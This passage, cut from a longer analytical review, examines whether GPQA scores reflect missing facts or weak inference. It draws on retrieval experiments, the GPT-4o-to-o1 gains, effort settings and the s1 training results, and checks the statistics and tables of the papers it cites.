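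Shao and colleagues also tried to improve the search by having Qwen expand each question into a longer query with useful background and some reasoning. This lowered the score with all three encoders, including a drop from 38.4% to 35.4% with ReasonIR, but raised it from 33.8% to 36.4% with you.com. On BRIGHT, longer queries written by GPT-4 improved ReasonIR's results. Shao and colleagues suspect that a 7-billion-parameter model is too weak to write good queries for GPQA. This is plausible, but the improvement with you.com counts against it, unless that was luck.

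### A separate search for each step

A single search also has to cover every step of the problem. *RAISE* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead searches separately for each step. The model breaks the question into subquestions and drafts a search query for each. It then rewrites each query to describe the reasoning that the step requires. The software searches Wikipedia with the new query and discards weak matches. The model uses the remaining passages to answer the subquestion, moves on to the next, and finally combines the answers.

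They tested three models on Diamond: Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | Mistral Small 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 22.2% | 40.9% | 42.4% |
| One search on the whole question | 23.2% | 40.4% | 46.0% |
| Subquestions without search | 26.3% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Subquestions used as search queries | 24.2% | 42.9% | 46.0% |
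| RAISE | 30.3% | 48.0% | 51.0% |

Searching once, with the whole question as the query, changed the three models' scores by +2, −1 and +7 questions, which is consistent with the small gains from CompactDS. RAISE beat chain of thought by 7 to 9 points in all three models. None of these gains is statistically significant at the 95% level if we treat the scores as independent samples, but three gains of similar size are harder to attribute to chance. Llama's gain is less impressive than it looks because its starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing.

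Splitting the question into subquestions, without any search, raised scores over chain of thought by 4.0 points for Llama, 4.5 for GPT-4o mini and 2.5 for Mistral. The rest of RAISE's gain, 4.0, 2.5 and 6.1 points respectively, is the best estimate of what the Wikipedia passages added, but each of these figures could be due to chance.

Searching more often was not enough by itself. When the software used the plain subquestions as queries, Llama and GPT-4o mini did worse than with no search, and Mistral gained only two questions. The improvement seems to have come from rewriting the queries. Oh and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate the passages, and people with chemistry training rated a sample of 20. Both sets of ratings showed fewer irrelevant passages with RAISE than with the other search methods.

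The rewritten queries also make it harder to tell what the models lacked. For a step that involves calculating the reduced mass of a molecule, the example query already contains the formula, so the model had recalled it before the search began and Wikipedia could only confirm it. In such cases the gain may come from overcoming recall failures, as in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues.

Another example involves the reaction of an alcohol with sulfuric acid. An ordinary search returned a passage on making a different class of compound, while RAISE returned one about acid and alkenes. The second passage describes how an alkene gains water, although Oh and colleagues present it as an explanation of the reverse reaction, in which the alcohol loses water. A chemist could work out the mechanism by reversing the steps, but a model that does this is inferring something the passage doesn't state.

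### Did the search find the right passage?

As in GPT-4's 2023 trial, the gains could be small because the questions require difficult inference or because the search or the reading went wrong. The same procedure worked much better on other exams. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, CompactDS raised Llama 3.1 8B from 39.8% to 53.1%. The 70B model scored 57.8% without retrieval, so retrieval closed about 74% of the gap between the two models. It closed 35% of the gap on MATH and 8% on GPQA. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang et al., 2026), Llama 3.1 8B also improved by 10 points on MMLU when it could search text of the kind used to train models and spend extra computation on reading the results.

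Llama 3.1 8B can therefore make good use of retrieved passages on some exams. On GPQA, though, the passages were a poor substitute for whatever lets the 70B model answer twice as many questions. The larger model probably has more factual knowledge and better reasoning, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether the search or the model was at fault. They took 100 passages from the approximate search, measured how much each one raised the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and put the top three in the prompt. On MMLU Pro, this "oracle" selection raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 53.1% to 63.1%, above the closed-book score of the 70B model. The 100 passages evidently included much better ones than the ordinary ranking had selected.

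The test overstates what a real search could achieve, because the selection uses the answer key. Some of the chosen passages may have made the model more likely to pick the right option without giving it a reason to. Lyu and colleagues did not run the test on GPQA or MATH, where it is harder to apply because the probability of the model's answer depends on the chain of thought it writes first. A large rise on GPQA would have suggested that the ranking was the problem. A score that stayed near 32% would have meant that the 100 passages lacked the facts or that the model couldn't use them.

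Lyu and colleagues print the passages retrieved for a GPQA question about the ratio of hydrogen atoms in two energy states in the atmosphere of Sirius. The approximate search returned an exercise about the radiation of Sirius's companion star, with nothing about hydrogen. The exact stage found a much more relevant forum thread, in which a student solves almost the same problem for another star using the Boltzmann factor, a formula for how rare high-energy states are at a given temperature.

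This is the right passage by most standards, but the thread's formula leaves out the number of quantum states at each energy level. For the levels in the Sirius question, the missing term multiplies the ratio by nine. A model that copies the thread's method gets a value nine times too small, which is one of the four options. A model that adds the missing term could probably have produced the full formula without the passage. Lyu and colleagues list the smaller value as the correct answer, which seems to be an error in their table or in the benchmark.

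## The jump from GPT-4o to o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, and published test results for it and for the more capable o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that GPT-4o, an ordinary model, scored 50.6% on Diamond and o1 scored 77.3%, a gain of 26.7 percentage points. The retrieval methods that researchers tried on ordinary models the following year raised scores by at most 9 points.

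Today's strongest models score higher still, but scientists saw this result as a turning point. In a *Nature* news article quoted by the website Human Progress, the chemist Andrew White says that chatbots had disappointed observers by hardly improving at scientific tasks since GPT-4, and that the o1 series changed this.

OpenAI also recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, so o1 became the first model to beat human experts on the benchmark. Its lead of 7 or 8 points has a standard error of about 4.4 if we treat the two scores as separate samples, so it could be due to chance. OpenAI doesn't state in its post how many experts took part, how long they had or whether they could look things up. o1 also scored below the 81.3% that Balachandran and colleagues give for experts on Diamond.

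### What OpenAI trained o1 to do

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training makes successful ways of answering more likely. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first isn't working. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) notes that the exact method is not public. OpenAI also shows users only a summary of the model's chain of thought, so outsiders can't read o1's full reasoning on a GPQA question to see whether it recalled a fact that GPT-4o missed or made better use of the same facts.

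GPT-4o probably wrote out some reasoning too. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, its published code for running such tests, uses prompts that call for a chain of thought. If OpenAI used similar prompts for the launch results, they compare a short chain of thought with a much longer one that training had improved.

Search almost certainly played no part in the jump from GPT-4o to o1. In its product announcement, OpenAI (2024) said o1-preview could not yet browse the web, and it presented the test results as evidence of better reasoning.

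### The gains by subject

| Diamond, single answer | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Gain, GPT-4o to o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% | 33.3 points |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% | 24.5 points |
| Biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% | 7.6 points |
| All questions | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 26.7 points |

These results suggest that the difficulty is inferential. Without being given any documents, o1 answered about 53 more questions correctly than GPT-4o did. The gain was largest in physics, where solutions often involve several steps of calculation, and smallest in biology, where they more often depend on knowledge. The same post reports an even larger gain on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition that requires few obscure facts, from 9.3% for GPT-4o to 74.4% for o1.

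Balachandran and colleagues found a similar ordering when they independently tested five reasoning models from four companies on Diamond. All five scored over 25 points higher in physics than in the other two subjects. The models wrote their longest chains of thought on chemistry problems but were still not accurate on them. The researchers interpreted the extra length as a sign that the models were struggling.

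However, those are differences in scores, and a model can score higher in physics without having gained more in it. GPT-4o already scored 19 points higher in physics than in chemistry. Which subject gained more also depends on how we measure the gain. By the formula for K and R, the share of questions solved without guessing roughly doubled in physics, from 46% to 90%, and rose in chemistry from 20% to 53%, or 2.6 times its earlier level. Physics gained more points, but chemistry gained more relative to where it started, and o1's physics score had little room left to rise.

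The biology result is too uncertain to support the argument. With only 19 questions, a gain of 7.6 points is between one and two more correct answers. If we treat the scores as separate samples, the gain has a standard error of about 15 points and a 95% range from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 38, which includes the gain in physics. The gains in physics and chemistry are clearly too large for chance, at about 5.5 and 3.5 times their standard errors, and so is the overall gain, at nearly six times. But the difference between the physics and chemistry gains, about 9 points, is no larger than its standard error, so the scores don't show which subject gained more.

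### Sixty-four answers from GPT-4o

o1 uses more computation per question than GPT-4o, and some of its gain might come from that alone. OpenAI's results include a partial check on this. It sampled 64 answers to each question from each model and took a majority vote.

| Diamond, majority vote of 64 | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 68.6% | 89.5% | 94.2% |
| Chemistry | 43.0% | 60.2% | 65.6% |
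| Biology | 63.2% | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| All questions | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |

Extra sampling from GPT-4o doesn't reproduce the jump, since voting across its samples raised its score from 50.6% to 56.1%, about a fifth of the way to o1's single-answer score. Voting helped most in physics, where it added 9.1 points, compared with only 2.8 in chemistry.

The 78.3% that OpenAI gives for o1-preview in the table looks wrong. The model's subject scores correspond to 77, 56 and 14 correct answers, which add up to 147, or 74.2%. The subject scores for o1 add up to 78.3%. If 74.2% is right, voting added about 1 point for o1-preview, much the same as for o1.

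Majority voting improves accuracy on a question only if the model picks the right option more often than any single wrong one. Suppose a model picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time. A majority vote over 64 answers is then right about 95% of the time. If the model instead picks the right option 30% of the time and one attractive wrong option 50% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy on that question from 30% to about 3%.

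GPT-4o's small gain from voting suggests that it repeated many of its errors across attempts. These errors could be factual, such as incorrect information about a reaction, or inferential, such as using the same wrong method each time. Voting also doesn't let any single attempt run longer or revisit its earlier steps, so it controls for the amount of computation but not for how o1 uses it.

Balachandran and colleagues also sampled repeatedly, but used the samples differently and reached a more favourable conclusion about ordinary models. They counted a question as solved if at least one of five attempts was right. By that measure, GPT-4o came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average score, which was below 80%. They infer that GPT-4o can often produce reasoning as accurate as a reasoning model's, and mainly lacks a way to identify it.

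This inference is weak on a multiple-choice test. Someone who guesses at random among four options has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five tries, about the same as GPT-4o's result. If GPT-4o had solved a third of the questions, as the formula implies, and guessed afresh each time on the rest, at least one of its five answers would have been right on about 84% of all questions. Its lower result is further evidence that it repeated wrong answers.

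### What else changed between the models

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than the time they spend reasoning. In o1's system card, a safety report published in December 2024, OpenAI (2024) lists scientific literature, reasoning data, paywalled content and specialized archives among the training material, but doesn't specify how much of this GPT-4o was also trained on. If o1 learned more chemistry from journals, part of its gain came from extra facts, even though nobody supplied documents during the test.

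A test of factual memory gives a rough idea of how much factual recall improved from GPT-4o to o1. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, each with a single indisputable answer. Answering from memory, GPT-4o got 38.2% right and o1-preview 42.7%. That 4.5-point gain is much smaller than o1-preview's 22.7-point gain on Diamond.

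OpenAI has published two SimpleQA scores for the full o1, 47% in the system card and 42.6% in the simple-evals table. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1-preview is biased in both directions. The questions were probably harder for GPT-4o, because the question writers kept only those that at least one earlier OpenAI model, usually a version of GPT-4, had answered incorrectly. But o1-preview declined to answer 9.2% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1.0%, so o1-preview may have declined some that it could have answered.

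A larger problem is that SimpleQA mostly covers facts found on Wikipedia. A model could learn a lot of organic chemistry without improving at questions about awards and television. The small gain makes it unlikely that a general increase in knowledge explains the jump, but it is weak evidence about specialist science.

OpenAI's simple-evals table lists GPQA scores of 46.0% to 53.1% for three versions of GPT-4o and 75.7% for o1. The gain is 22.6 to 29.7 points, depending on which GPT-4o is the baseline. Scores have also risen among models not trained to produce a long chain of thought. GPT-4.1, from 2025, scored 66.3%, although its SimpleQA score of 41.6% was only slightly above GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5 scored 69.5% on GPQA and 62.5% on SimpleQA. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* describes that model as a product of scaling up unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from large amounts of text,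 and contrasts this with scaling up reasoning.

GPT-4.5 thus came within 4 points of o1-preview through a different method that greatly increased its factual knowledge. This counts against treating o1's gain as proof that GPQA mainly tests inference. The evidence is uncertain, because both ordinary models came out after o1, and their training may have included worked solutions from reasoning models or copies of GPQA questions. GPT-4.1's result also suggests that better training can raise the score considerably without adding much general knowledge.

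### How much could better recall explain?

Longer reasoning may also have helped o1 recall facts that GPT-4o had stored but failed to use. Gekhman et al. and Calderon et al. found that reasoning helped other models in this way on simple factual questions. The effect could be large on GPQA because one missing fact is enough to make an answer wrong.

Suppose each question needs five facts, GPT-4o recalls each with an independent chance of 87%, and it guesses among the four options when it can't work out the answer. It would recall all five facts on 50% of the questions, and to match its score of 50.6%, it would have to combine them correctly 68% of the time. A model that also recalled half of the facts GPT-4o misses, but was no better at inference, would have all five on 71% of the questions and score about 62%. Better recall would therefore account for 11 of the 26.7 points gained from GPT-4o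 to o1.

SimpleQA suggests a much smaller effect. On that benchmark, o1-preview gained 4.5 points, equivalent to recovering 7% of the answers that GPT-4o missed or declined to give. If o1 recovered the same share of the facts in this example, its Diamond score would rise by 1 to 2 points. The true effect could lie between these estimates or outside them, since the five facts and the 87% are only illustrative.

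A cleaner test would use the same model and vary only how long it reasons. OpenAI's launch post includes a chart of o1's accuracy against the computation it uses while answering, but for the AIME, not GPQA.

### What o1 could do without documents

The result shows that language models had not reached the limit of what they could do on GPQA without search. By the formula, o1 solved about 70% of the Diamond questions without guessing, so it must have had all the necessary facts for at least that share of them. If it could often rule out wrong options, so that half its guesses were correct, the share would still be about 55%. Whether the facts came from broader training data or from better recall, o1 didn't need outside documents.

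GPT-4o's score shows only that it had everything it needed to answer about a third of the questions. On the others, it may have lacked facts that o1 had learned in training, or it may have had all the facts and reasoned badly.

Either explanation could also account for the questions that o1 still got wrong. Most of them were in chemistry, where its single answers were right 64.7% of the time and a vote over 64 answers raised this only to 65.6%. These errors were evidently consistent, so more attempts of the same kind would not have fixed them. A search might have helped if o1 lacked facts about particular reactions, but it would have done little if o1 had the facts and kept losing track of the molecule's structure.

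## More thinking from the same model, and small models that know few facts

Comparing GPT-4o with o1 can't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, but in other experiments one model answers the same questions more than once, and only the amount of thinking changes.

### Longer answers on harder questions

Balachandran and colleagues at Microsoft ran four ordinary models and five reasoning models on Diamond five times each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and o3-mini averaged 76% to 78%, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking averaged 72% to 73%. The top three reached similar accuracy with very different amounts of text: o3-mini produced about twice as many tokens (word fragments) as o1, and Claude produced about six times as many as o1.

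This still compares different models, so it is weak evidence of how much any one of them gains by thinking longer. The reasoning models' long but often wrong answers in chemistry also don't show whether thinking longer helps, because shorter answers might have been even less accurate.

A long answer can be a sign that a model has gone wrong, even if extra thinking helps. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model and tested it on 30 competition problems from the AIME. When they resampled its answers until each one fitted under a length limit, accuracy was higher with tighter limits. But accuracy also rose, from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two problems, when they made the same model continue past the point where it would have stopped. They suggest that short answers tend to be the ones in which the model started with the right approach, while long ones contain mistakes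 and backtracking.

### One model at low and high effort

Many reasoning models have a setting that limits how much they think. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined ten science benchmarks into a suite called SciReas and ran six models from 2025 on it at low and high effort. The suite includes all 448 questions of the GPQA main set.

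| Model | GPQA, low effort | GPQA, high effort | Change in points | Cost of high effort, whole suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 63.4% | 73.9% | +10.5 | 7.9 times |
| o4-mini | 69.4% | 74.6% | +5.2 | 5.8 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.8% | 69.0% | +5.2 | 4.1 times |
| o3 | 75.4% | 79.9% | +4.5 | 3.3 times |
| GPT-5 | 79.2% | 82.4% | +3.1 | 4.3 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.1% | 79.5% | −0.6 | 11.7 times |

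Five of the six models improved, but only o3-mini's gain is clearly too large to be chance. It is 3.4 times its standard error if we treat the two scores as separate samples. The average gain of 4.7 points is almost four times its standard error on the same assumption, but that ratio somewhat overstates the certainty because all six models answered the same questions.

These gains are much smaller than the 26.7 points between GPT-4o and o1, but low effort still allows a good deal of thinking. For Claude and Gemini, it meant a budget of 1,024 tokens. Gemini already scored 80.1% with that budget and got three fewer questions right with no limit. The strongest models also had less room to improve, especially if some of the remaining questions are faulty. However, o3-mini gained twice as much as Claude Sonnet 4 from almost the same starting score. Its bill also grew about twice as much, so its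 low setting may have restricted thinking more.

Across the suite, extra effort helped more on mathematical questions. Li and colleagues counted any question with a standalone number as mathematical, a rule that would include a biology question mentioning 3 mice but miss a derivation written only in symbols. The results for individual benchmarks are less consistent. o3-mini gained 20.3 points on SciBench, a set of college-level science problems, and only 2.3 on LabBench, a set of practical biology tasks. GPT-5 gained 1.6 points on SciBench and 7.8 on LabBench.

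Li and colleagues also collected the questions that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong at low effort and right at high effort. Their list includes 41 GPQA questions, of which 31 are in chemistry, 8 in physics and 2 in biology. Chemistry makes up only 41% of the main set, so this points to larger benefits in chemistry than the Microsoft results might suggest. Chemistry probably also had the most wrong answers to correct, as it did for o1. But a gain of 10.5 points means o3-mini alone must have corrected at least 47 answers, so the list is either incomplete or based on different runs.

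Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare wrong low-effort answers with right high-effort ones from the whole suite, and it classified 91% of the failures as poor reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The researchers' own figure, from a sample of 80, was 90%. The experiment's design almost guarantees a high figure, because both answers came from the same model, and a fact that the model had never stored can rarely explain why only one of them was right. The result leaves open whether the model failed to recall a stored fact or combined its facts badly. These are hard to tell apart in a written answer, where a fact the model didn't recall can look just like a skipped step.

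### Thinking switched off

Hybrid models, which let the user switch thinking on or off, should show a larger contrast. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested one of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on GPQA and two mathematics benchmarks and found that it did better with thinking on.

Li and colleagues list the same model at 55.8% on the GPQA main set with thinking on and off. An exact tie on 448 questions is possible, but a copying error seems more likely, since most of the model's other scores changed a lot. Its score on a set of undergraduate physics problems rose from 31.0% to 59.8% with thinking on. The larger Qwen3-32B solved 3,208 of the suite's 15,567 questions only with thinking on. Some of those will be lucky guesses, and the figure leaves out the questions it solved only with thinking off.

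*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* found that Qwen3-8B still reasoned with thinking off, using words such as "Wait" before changing course. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports similar behaviour on Diamond, apparently also with thinking off. Qwen3-8B's answers there were about 60% longer than those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of similar size, and contained 196 words or phrases that signal reflection, while the other model's contained none. Comparing the two modes therefore measures the effect of more reasoning versus less, and probably understates the total value of reasoning.

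### More thinking about short factual questions

If longer reasoning mainly helped models recall facts, it should also help on questions that ask for a single fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested this with 14 reasoning models on closed-book versions of SimpleQA and two other sets of factual questions. Most of the models did not improve consistently with longer reasoning. Five of them also appear in the SciReas results.

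| Model | GPQA, low to high effort | Factual questions, with more thinking |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | +10.5 points | No consistent gain |
| o4-mini | +5.2 points | Almost no change |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.2 points | Less than 2 points |
| GPT-5 | +3.1 points | 3–5 points at first on one set, then no more |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.6 points | Over 6 points on SimpleQA up to 1,024 tokens, then no more |

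o3-mini is the clearest case. More thinking helped it substantially on GPQA, but on SimpleQA its accuracy showed no steady rise and its share of wrong answers grew by 12 points. The prompt told most models to answer only when they were sure, and longer reasoning often made them more willing to try. For gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, 95% of the new errors on SimpleQA were on questions that it had declined at low effort. In one example, it first suggested that a researcher had "maybe" received an honour in 2005, then invented supporting details until it was fairly sure. The answer was wrong.

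Zhao and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a result from information theory. They consider arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, which nobody can work out from general principles. Let I be the amount of information that the trained model holds about the right answer, and let m be the number of equally likely answers. However long the model thinks, and however many samples it draws, its error rate is at least

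1 − (I + log 2)/log m.

With 1,000 possible birthdays and no stored information, the bound implies an error rate of at least 90%, however long the model thinks. This is a loose bound, since random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time. With four options, the bound is only 50%, compared with 75% for guessing.

Answers to GPQA questions are usually not arbitrary in this sense. A model that knows the relation between a state's lifetime and its energy can work out an answer it has never seen. Zhao and colleagues call such cases compute-limited, because the model has the information but hasn't fully extracted or used it. The term covers both failures to recall information and difficulty drawing inferences, so we can't tell from the theory which of the two longer reasoning fixes on GPQA.

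Gekhman and colleagues found that turning reasoning on helps models recall simple facts. Zhao and colleagues agree that thinking can beat not thinking, but their results concern letting a model that already thinks do so for longer. Most of the benefit to recall seems to come early. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA, recall had stopped improving by 1,024 tokens, the budget that Li and colleagues used as their low setting. The gains from low to high effort on GPQA are therefore more likely to reflect better inference than better recall.

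This argument is weaker for questions that need several facts. A SimpleQA question needs only one, which a model either recalls quickly or doesn't. In a synthesis problem, the model may not know which reaction to recall until it has worked out the product of the previous step, so recall could keep improving as the chain of thought grows.

### Small models and obscure facts

The separation between factual knowledge and Diamond scores is clearer in small reasoning models. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on SimpleQA and a second factual benchmark. The small reasoning models were generally not much more accurate than ordinary models of the same size, although they declined to answer less often. Larger reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's, did become more accurate. On Diamond, however, o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller version of o1, scored 60.0%, 9.4 points above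 GPT-4o.

Claude Sonnet 4 isn't especially small, but it shows how much lower a model can score on factual questions than on GPQA. When Zhao and colleagues told it to answer factual questions only if it was sure, it declined more than 80% of them, so it got fewer than 20% right. It scored 63.8% to 69.0% on GPQA, which means it solved more than half of the questions even after correcting for guessing. Part of the gap comes from caution, because a model may know an answer and decline to give it. GPT-5 mini was just as reluctant, and the researchers dropped the instruction for both models.

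GPQA may still require many facts, even though models with low SimpleQA scores can do well on it. SimpleQA asks for obscure trivia, and a model could fail nearly every question on it and still know most of a graduate textbook.

Li and colleagues provide a more relevant test of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B. Versions of these models with extra training in mathematics wrote out their reasoning on GPQA questions, and DeepSeek-R1 extracted the general scientific statements from it. A language model then turned each statement into a multiple-choice question with four to six wrong options. One sample question asks what causes hyperfine structure, a splitting of the lines in a type of spectroscopy. The original Qwen model answered 72.3% of the GPQA-based questions correctly and the original Llama model 70.9%. Guessing would give 14% to 20%, so each model had learned roughly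 two-thirds of the statements.

Small models evidently contain a lot of the scientific knowledge involved in GPQA. The two-thirds figure is probably too high for the facts that the questions need, because the statements came from related versions of the same models. A crucial fact missing from both versions of a model would not have appeared in the reasoning, so it would not have become a test question. Recognising a fact among options is also easier than recalling it unprompted.

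If a question needs five facts and a solver has an independent two-thirds chance of knowing each one, it will know all five only 13% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.3% on the GPQA main set, which means it solved about 14% of the questions without guessing. Missing facts could explain much of that low score, even though the model recalled most of the facts when asked about them one at a time.

A poor SimpleQA score is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has the facts for GPQA, but it is evidence against the idea that GPQA mainly rewards knowing a huge number of rare facts of every kind. Good general knowledge of physics and chemistry, which even a fairly small model can hold, seems to help a lot.

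### A thousand worked examples

Training can also separate the two kinds of difficulty, if it changes how a model reasons without teaching it much science. The *s1* experiment came close to doing this. Muennighoff and colleagues took Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, and trained it on 1,000 questions with long solutions written by one of Google's reasoning models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

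The model's Diamond score rose from 49.0% to 56.6%, a gain of 15 questions. The researchers then extended its reasoning by blocking the marker that ends it and adding the word "Wait", up to a set number of times. This raised the score to 59.6%, 21 questions above the original model. If we treat the scores as separate samples, the total gain of 10.6 points is just over twice its standard error, but neither step's gain is significant alone.

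The effect of "Wait" is particularly uncertain. In a separate comparison that blocked the stop marker twice, the score rose from 57.6% to 59.6% (four questions) with "Wait" but fell to 55.1% (five questions) with no added word.

A thousand examples can hardly have taught the model much of the science in GPQA. Suppose each solution contained five scientific facts new to the model. This is a generous estimate, because over half of the original pool of questions came from a single collection of mathematics problems. The final set covered 50 fields, so the model would have learned an average of 100 facts in each. These are unlikely to be the facts it lacked on 21 Diamond questions. The researchers had also removed training questions that shared a sequence of eight words with a test question.

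The solutions were also an unreliable source of facts. An automatic check judged only 53.6% of their final answers correct. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning.

They also trained the same model on the full pool of about 59,000 examples. If the gain came from new facts, 59 times as many examples should have taught the model far more of them. It scored 58.1%, one question better than the 57.6% it scored with 1,000 examples under the same conditions. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 6.6 points to a gain of 8.6, so the extra data could still have a moderate benefit. Training on the 1,000 examples with the longest solutions gave 59.6%, while training on 1,000 random examples gave 52.0%. We would expect this if the model was learning to work at length, although these differences could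 also be due to chance.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the original model had already learned to reason from the trillions of tokens in its initial training, and that the examples only activated this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats the claim from the same experiment, so it adds no independent support. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) similarly concludes from mathematics tests that reasoning models mainly learn when to use skills that ordinary models already have. In its experiments, an ordinary model writes the answer while signals from a reasoning model steer it toward particular kinds of reasoning steps.

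Neither experiment rules out better recall, and Li and colleagues argue that training on mathematics alone improves recall. But the *s1* result gives a rough lower limit on what the original model knew. By the formula for K and R, the model solved about 32% of Diamond without guessing before the training, and 46% afterwards when forced to think longer. If the training added almost no science, the model must already have stored the facts for at least 46% of the questions, including many it had got wrong.

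## Search inside a reasoning model's chain of thought

A single search before a model starts reasoning can miss a fact the model needs several steps later. In early 2025, several groups tried agentic search, which lets reasoning models look things up while they reason. In *Search-o1*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) built such a system around QwQ-32B-Preview, an early 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba.

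### How a search interrupts the reasoning

On Diamond, QwQ hedged with the word "perhaps" more than 30 times per answer on average, which the researchers took as a sign of missing knowledge. In one of their examples, QwQ recalls the compound quinuclidine as a seven-membered ring. It is actually a cage of six-membered rings, so a search could have corrected the mistake. But a model can also hedge about a calculation, and it can get a fact wrong without hedging, in which case nothing prompts it to search.

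Search-o1 uses a prompt that lets QwQ search the web by writing a query between two markers. When the closing marker appears, the software stops the model, sends the query to Bing and collects the text of up to ten pages. Because these pages are long and mostly irrelevant, QwQ first reads them in a separate pass, together with the query and its reasoning so far, and writes a short note with the useful information, or writes that it found none. The software inserts only this note into the chain of thought, and QwQ continues reasoning from there. It can search again until it reaches a fixed limit.

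The paper illustrates this with a GPQA question about a three-step synthesis that starts from trans-cinnamaldehyde. The solver has to count the carbon atoms in the final product. The first and third steps each add one carbon, and the second adds none. Without the structure of trans-cinnamaldehyde, a model has to guess the starting number, and a wrong guess makes the final count wrong. In the illustration, Search-o1 pauses to look up the structure, then continues.

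The paper also prints part of a real run on this question, and that run goes differently. QwQ correctly describes the first reaction, adds "I think", and searches to make sure. The note confirms the reaction and gives the number of carbons in the starting compound, but it also contains the false claim that the later steps add no carbon, so its final count is one too low. QwQ rejects that claim, works through the third step itself, and gets the right answer.

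### Eleven more questions on Diamond

| QwQ-32B-Preview | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | All of Diamond | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 75.6% | 39.8% | 68.4% | 58.1% | 115 |
| One search before reasoning | 76.7% | 38.7% | 73.7% | 58.6% | 116 |
| Search while reasoning, no condensing | 76.7% | 46.2% | 68.4% | 61.6% | 122 |
| Search-o1 | 77.9% | 47.3% | 78.9% | 63.6% | 126 |

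A single search on the whole question gained one right answer. Letting QwQ search while it reasoned gained seven, and condensing the pages into notes added four more. Together, these two steps raised the score by 5.5 percentage points. The standard error of that gain is about 4.9 points if we treat the two scores as separate samples, so it could be due to chance. In a question-by-question comparison, the gain would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 32 answers switched between right and wrong.

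Some answers would change between runs even without search, because QwQ's settings include randomness. If it had an even chance of answering correctly on each of 60 of the questions, two identical closed-book runs would typically differ by five or six right answers.

The search methods also had a small advantage. When a run with search ended without a final answer, the researchers used QwQ's closed-book answer instead. The closed-book run had no such fallback, and the researchers don't report how often they used it.

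Lyu and colleagues mistakenly listed 61.6% as the score for ordinary retrieval with a search engine when they compared their own results with these. In the Search-o1 results, QwQ scored 61.6% when it searched while reasoning and 58.6% with ordinary retrieval.

### A single search that did as well

Lyu and colleagues also ran QwQ, with the same text-generation settings, and its closed-book score was again 58.1%. One retrieval pass before it started reasoning raised this to 63.1%, or 125 right answers, whether the passages came from their CompactDS collection or from Google. Search-o1 got one more question right, but it also searched during the reasoning and used a separate pass to condense the pages. Lyu and colleagues removed text that overlapped with the test questions, whereas the Search-o1 paper describes no such filter.

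This weakens the case for searching during the reasoning, at least on GPQA. If QwQ usually had to get halfway through a problem before discovering what it needed, a search on the question alone shouldn't have done as well. The two methods may have corrected answers to different questions, but neither paper gives results for individual questions.

It is less clear why a single search raised QwQ's score by ten questions in one experiment and by one in the other. Lyu and colleagues gave QwQ only the passages closest to the question and used a better tool for reading PDFs, while Search-o1 gave it the top ten documents. Chance could also explain the nine-question difference.

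The prompts also differed, which may matter as much as the search. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, QwQ without search scored 83.2% in the Search-o1 experiment and 91.0% in the other. That 7.8-point difference is larger than any gain from search in the Diamond results above.

Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, answered 18 fewer questions correctly on the GPQA main set when it used retrieval from CompactDS. QwQ may have avoided a similar drop because a long chain of thought gives a model time to check a passage against its own working and discard it, as QwQ did with the wrong carbon count. Neither team tested this explanation.

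### Smaller gains from a better model

*WebThinker* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025), by several of the Search-o1 researchers, repeats the comparison with a later version of QwQ-32B and a more capable search tool. When QwQ calls the tool, a separate run of the model searches, follows links and searches again if necessary before returning the information.

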